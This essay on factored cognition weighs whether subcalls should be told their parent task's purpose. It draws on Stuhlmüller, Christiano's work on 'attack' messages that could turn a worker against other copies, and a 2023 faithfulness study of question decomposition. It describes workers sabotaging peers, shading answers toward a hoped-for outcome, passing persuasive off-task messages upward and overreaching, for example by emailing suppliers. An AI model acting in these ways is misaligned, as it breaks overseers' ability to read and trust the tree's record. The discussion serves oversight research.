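- A model can learn to imitate short, simple steps.
- A short message has little room for anything that would make a worker misbehave.
- Workers who do only the job in front of them are easy to follow.

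### Small steps and a full record

Someone who has worked in an ordinary office for three years knows thousands of things that nobody wrote down. Stuhlmüller kept the workspaces separate and short so that no such "unobserved latent state" would build up. A supervisor can open any workspace and see everything the worker had to go on. A bad result would then have to come from a series of steps that people had approved. Stuhlmüller thought this was far from a guarantee but a much better place to start.

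Stating the purpose does no harm to bounded context. The parent writes the purpose into the message, which gives the supervisor one more sentence to read. If a subcall inherits the parent's whole conversation, there is also a record, but perhaps nobody has time to read it.

The length of a purpose statement matters more in a deep tree. Suppose each statement takes a generous 60 tokens, or about 45 words. A call at depth 10 has ten ancestors, so including every ancestor's purpose adds 600 tokens to its context. Including only the purposes of the two nearest ancestors adds 120.

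Neither figure is large for a current model. But at depth 100 the full set of purposes would take 6,000 tokens, while two levels would still take 120. Bounded context requires a fixed limit, so each call can include only a fixed number of levels. If every call down to depth 10 splits its question in two, the tree has 2,046 subcalls. Including the full set in each one would add about 1.1 million tokens across the tree, compared with about 245,000 for two levels.

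If each call receives only two purposes, a call ten levels down no longer has the root question's purpose. If its subtask fits the two purposes it has but not the root's, it has no way to detect the mismatch. A call higher up has to catch the mistake, as an officer higher up must in an army that follows the same rule.

### One question, forty purposes

Stating the purpose hurts reuse more. In Stuhlmüller's scheme, the system checks whether any worker has already had exactly the same workspace and, if so, repeats what that worker did. He expected this to save a lot of work on simple operations. For example, whenever a worker has to do something to every item on a list, the same small questions come up about whether the list is empty and what its first item is.

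Suppose 40 parents need the list price of a 12-metre electric bus. Without purpose statements, they send identical messages, and one answer is enough for all of them. If each attaches a different purpose, the system needs 40 answers.

The loss can also spread down the tree. If the question needs five more levels of subquestions, and every call above the bottom level asks two, there are 63 calls, including the one that answers the original question.

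| What each message carries | Calls needed for 40 parents |
|---|---|
| No purpose | 63 |
| The parent's purpose | 102 |
| Purposes from two levels up | 180 |
| Every ancestor's purpose | 2,520 |

When each message carries the purposes from the two levels above it, the 40 versions of the question all differ, and so do the versions of its two subquestions. One level further down, both purposes come from inside this part of the tree, so the messages can match again and the system can share the answers. If every message carries every ancestor's purpose, the messages never match. The two middle figures are optimistic because they assume that workers split all 40 versions of the question in the same way, and a worker that knows the purpose may well split it differently.

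Some of this loss isn't real, though. Sharing one answer saves work only if the answer suits every parent that gets it. If ten of the 40 parents are working for cities that lease their buses, the stored list price will mislead all ten, and no subcall will reconsider the question. The most common questions are also routine ones, such as whether a list is empty, and under the break-even rule a parent wouldn't attach a purpose to those anyway.

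Wording the purpose more generally also helps. The 40 purposes might involve only four uses of the figure: a purchase cost, an insurance value, a check on an advertisement and a line in a grant application. If the parents state only the use, four answers are enough. The omitted project name was the less useful part of the statement.

A similar argument for leaving out the purpose concerns imitation. Stuhlmüller wanted to record what people did in each workspace and train a model to do the same, and more varied messages would mean fewer examples of each. He was also concerned that a model would act when it should have left the step to a person, because even a low rate of such mistakes could lead to a series of them. In 2018 he did not expect machine learning to take over general question-answering soon. The argument is weak now because current models can follow an ordinary sentence of purpose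 that is new to them.

### Messages that turn a worker

Christiano worries that some message, which he calls an attack, might make a worker stop cooperating. For instance, a clever argument might persuade a copy of Christiano to sabotage the other copies. Asking ten copies would not help, because the same argument would persuade all ten. He hopes instead to break every question into pieces too simple to contain an attack.

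For this he needs a measure of simplicity. He imagines drawing questions at random from everything he might think of asking. Half the time, he draws one question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. The complexity of a question *Q* is then

> k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

where μ(*Q*) is the chance of drawing *Q*. Common questions are simple by this measure, and rare ones are complex.

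A subquestion can be more common than any of its parent questions if many of them ask it. Someone might ask when an event happened to find out whether it helped cause the Great Depression, or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. If each parent asks *N* subquestions, Christiano shows that the subquestion is simpler than its parent as long as no single parent accounts for more than 1/(2*N*) of the total probability of its possible parents. With 16 subquestions, the limit is 1/32. This means a worker should not be able to guess the parent's question from its own.

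A purpose statement gives the worker information about the parent task, which it is not supposed to be able to guess. Suppose 40 equally likely parent tasks could lead to a request for the price of a bus. Each has a 1/40 share of the total, which is low enough to meet the condition. If the message identifies the parent, that parent's share rises to 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. The formula then allows the message to be up to five bits more complex than its parent. Stating only one of four general uses would leave about ten possible parents, each with a share of 1/10, which is still too high. General wording therefore helps reuse more than security.

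Losing the guarantee does not prove the message is dangerous, because the formula gives only a minimum for how common a message is, and the message may be simple for other reasons. Christiano also says his definition can't be the right one and expects a better one.

His estimates give a rough idea of how strict the limit would have to be. He feels fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions contain no attack, and fairly unsafe assuming it of 10³⁰. A team could test about the equivalent of 100 million random questions. One person writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people would produce two million, and he thinks some deliberate searching would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would.

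Two words chosen from a vocabulary of 10,000 can make 100 million combinations. Most word combinations are nonsense, but there must still be far more than 100 million sensible purpose statements of nineteen words, and probably more than 100 million sensible questions as long as the bare one about the bus. Anyone who needs this much security has to give up purpose statements and much of ordinary English. Christiano accepts this loss. In his scheme, no translator would look at a whole sentence, so translations would get worse, and eventually the system might only be able to recommend a dictionary.

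Developers whose subagents read web pages and contracts have already given up this kind of protection. An attack on their systems is much more likely to come from a document than from the parent's nineteen words, so Christiano's argument is little reason for them to withhold the purpose.

### Fresh contexts and a wrong suggestion

Separate contexts might also keep a worker from favoring the answer somebody wants. Ansh Radhakrishnan and colleagues, nearly all of them at Anthropic, tested this in 2023 in *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model-generated reasoning*. They call reasoning faithful if it shows how the model actually reached its answer. They gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four collections, to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3.

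One example question is whether Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step in a single context. It can also write subquestions and answer them in that context. In factored decomposition, each subquestion goes to a fresh context without the original question, so the copy of the model that gives the size of an average pouch isn't told about Scooby Doo.

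| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Subquestions in fresh contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Correct answers when the user suggests a wrong one | 64.7% | 56.5% | 72.6% |
| Answers that change after a mistake enters the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |

Fresh contexts were about four percentage points less accurate than either of the other methods on ordinary questions, and only 2.1 points more accurate than a model that saw worked examples but did no reasoning.

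The second row comes from adding a sentence in which the user says he thinks a particular wrong answer is correct. Accuracy fell with all three methods, but it fell least with fresh contexts, which also gave the most correct answers. The researchers found no case of the model's reasoning mentioning the suggestion, so someone reading the reasoning would not have known that the suggestion had any influence.

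For the last row, the researchers put a mistake into the model's reasoning and had the model continue from there. If the answer rarely changes, the model is probably not relying much on what it has written. By this test, splitting the question made the reasoning more faithful even in one context, and using fresh contexts made it slightly more faithful still. Fresh contexts also did best when the researchers cut the reasoning short to see how much of it the model needed.

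The two methods with subquestions come closest to a comparison between workers who know the wider question and workers who don't. The method whose workers knew it scored 3.8 points higher on ordinary questions, but 16.1 points lower when the user suggested a wrong answer. By these figures, fresh contexts would give more correct answers if users suggested a wrong answer to more than about 19 per cent of questions.

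But a purpose statement contains much less than the whole question, and the damage came from the user's opinion about the answer. The parent should say how the answer will be used ("The city will use your figure as the purchase cost") and leave out which answer anyone hopes for ("The mayor hopes to show that electric buses are cheaper"). This takes some care, because the parent has usually read both. Even with fresh contexts, the user's suggestion lowered accuracy by 9.2 points, probably because the model could still see it when splitting the question and combining the answers.

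Separate contexts did not protect against every bias. When the correct answer in every worked example was A, the bias had little effect on any of the three methods, and the differences between them were too small to support a conclusion.

Isolation also meant that the model sometimes asked a subquestion that couldn't be answered without more context, got no useful answer, and asked nearly the same question again. This may explain some of the lost accuracy, and adding a sentence stating the purpose might have recovered part of it.

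Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested only one model, and models have changed a great deal since 2023. In 2026, Cognition reported that code reviewers did best without the coding agent's context, which supports the same conclusion, but it gave no figures. A direct test would be cheap to run. Researchers could give many copies of a current model the same contracts, tell half that the city hopes electric buses are cheaper and half that it hopes diesel buses are, and ask each copy for the ten-year cost of an electric bus. Any difference between the two groups' average estimates would be due to the stated hope.

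### Workers who only do their jobs

Supporters of narrow workers want a decomposition tree to be readable in the way an office would be if everyone did only the work on their own desk. An inspector could find out what that office was doing by reading its memos, because nobody would be pursuing a plan that the memos left out.

A worker who multiplies 347 by 8 should answer 2,776 because that is the product. If the worker also knows that the council will close a swimming pool when the parent's total passes 23,500, it may have a reason to prefer a different number. The supervisor then has to ask both whether the answer is right and whether the worker chose it for its effect. A purpose statement is meant to give workers an interest in the effect of their answers, because without that interest they would never mention the chargers.

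Critics of factored cognition have described how this could go wrong even when every worker means well. A worker far down the tree ignores its question and instead argues that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. Its parent finds the argument convincing and passes it up. In a tree of millions of calls, even a rare kind of message will turn up many times, and the ones that reach the top will be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true.

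Unfortunately, the warning about the leased buses looks much the same. The parent asked for a price, and the subcall sent back something else that it thought the parent needed. One difference is that the parent can check the warning, because a specific page of a contract shows the lease. So a subcall that objects should cite any evidence it has and address only its parent, which should check that evidence before telling anyone above. The two-levels-up rule also gives some protection, because a worker who doesn't know what the person at the top wants will find it harder to write a message that appeals to them.

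Returning the literal answer first and the objection separately keeps most of the record readable. A supervisor can check the answer without considering the purpose, then judge the objection by itself. The purpose may still have influenced the answer too.

Good local work doesn't guarantee a good result either. In one of Christiano's examples, one worker answers the question of what the user wants, and another works out what behaviour would be best according to that answer. Each job is innocent, but the system as a whole ends up pursuing its own approximation of what the user wants. Christiano thinks whoever splits the questions has to understand this danger, and that being sensible is not enough. He also expects a cooperative worker to volunteer helpful information and help the group notice its mistakes, which is hard for a worker who has only the question itself.

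A subordinate given a purpose but no limits may overreach. A subcall told only that the city wants an accurate comparison might write to the manufacturer for a quotation or correct another worker's figures. Military orders therefore state constraints alongside the purpose, but a written constraint works only if the subordinate follows it. A developer can also withhold the tools a subcall would need to overreach, for example by letting it read the contracts but not send email.

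Hiding the purpose is also dangerous, because a worker who does not know what a task is for cannot object if the purpose is harmful.

### Whether the premise survives

If subtasks sometimes need a purpose statement, it is not obvious what is left of the premise that they can be self-contained.

One answer is that stating the purpose doesn't change bounded context, because it only makes the question longer. A worker can answer "What is the list price of a 12-metre electric bus, for use as the purchase cost in a ten-year comparison?" without knowing anything else about the task. The added text is small and fixed, at about 120 tokens, and it stays on the record. Ought's use of "mostly" allows for this addition.

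This argument is right about size, but it needs a limit. Without one, a developer could paste in the parent's entire conversation and call the result a very long question, and every subtask would count as self-contained. The argument also doesn't meet Christiano's condition, which depends on what the message reveals about the parent.

Sceptics draw the opposite conclusion, that a subtask that needs its purpose stated was never self-contained. Some argue from experience in engineering, where members of a design team have to keep explaining their parts to each other because the best fix for a fault in one part is often a change to another. The Claude model's loss of accuracy in fresh contexts supports them a little. So does Ought's relay, where even players who could read the whole problem struggled to continue one another's work.

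A purpose statement is mainly a safeguard against the occasional bad split. The sceptics would have a strong case if most subtasks needed one, but in the invented figures for the bus example, 95 in 100 were sound without it. If the true number were 50, it would be hard to keep calling the subtasks self-contained.

An experiment could help settle this by giving workers no purpose, then the parent's purpose, then two levels of purpose, then every ancestor's, and repeating the test in deeper and deeper trees. If two levels recovered most of the lost accuracy at every depth, a slightly longer question would be enough. If workers needed more levels as trees got deeper, the premise would fail for that kind of work.

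Developers can include the purpose in some calls and omit it from others, so they don't have to wait for the result. This seems the best of the three approaches, because the reasons for bounded context don't apply equally to every call.

| Job of the call | State the purpose? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic or handling a list | No | It will learn nothing new, and other parents can reuse the answer |
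| Reading documents the parent has not read | Yes | It may find that the question is wrong |
| Checking whether an answer is true | No | It should not lean towards the answer the parent wants |
| Checking whether a subtask fits the goal | Yes | It can't do the job otherwise |
| Voting with other calls on one answer | Usually not | A hint in the purpose could push all the votes the same way |

The two kinds of checker need different context. A call that verifies the £450,000 price against the manufacturer's list doesn't need information about the city, but that information is nearly all a call needs to decide whether the list price was worth asking for.

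A parent could also divide the bus question between two subcalls. The first gets the question without the purpose and returns the price, so the purpose cannot influence the price. The second gets that price, the city's contracts and the purpose, and reports only whether the price suits the purpose. Forty parents with different purposes could share one price, but each would need its own check. Both subcalls may have to read the same documents, which isn't worthwhile for a two-page price list but might be for a figure the city will use to decide how to spend £18 million.

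Withholding the purpose works only if nothing else in the message reveals it. If a parent asks a checker to confirm that the price is "low enough", the wording reveals which answer is preferred.
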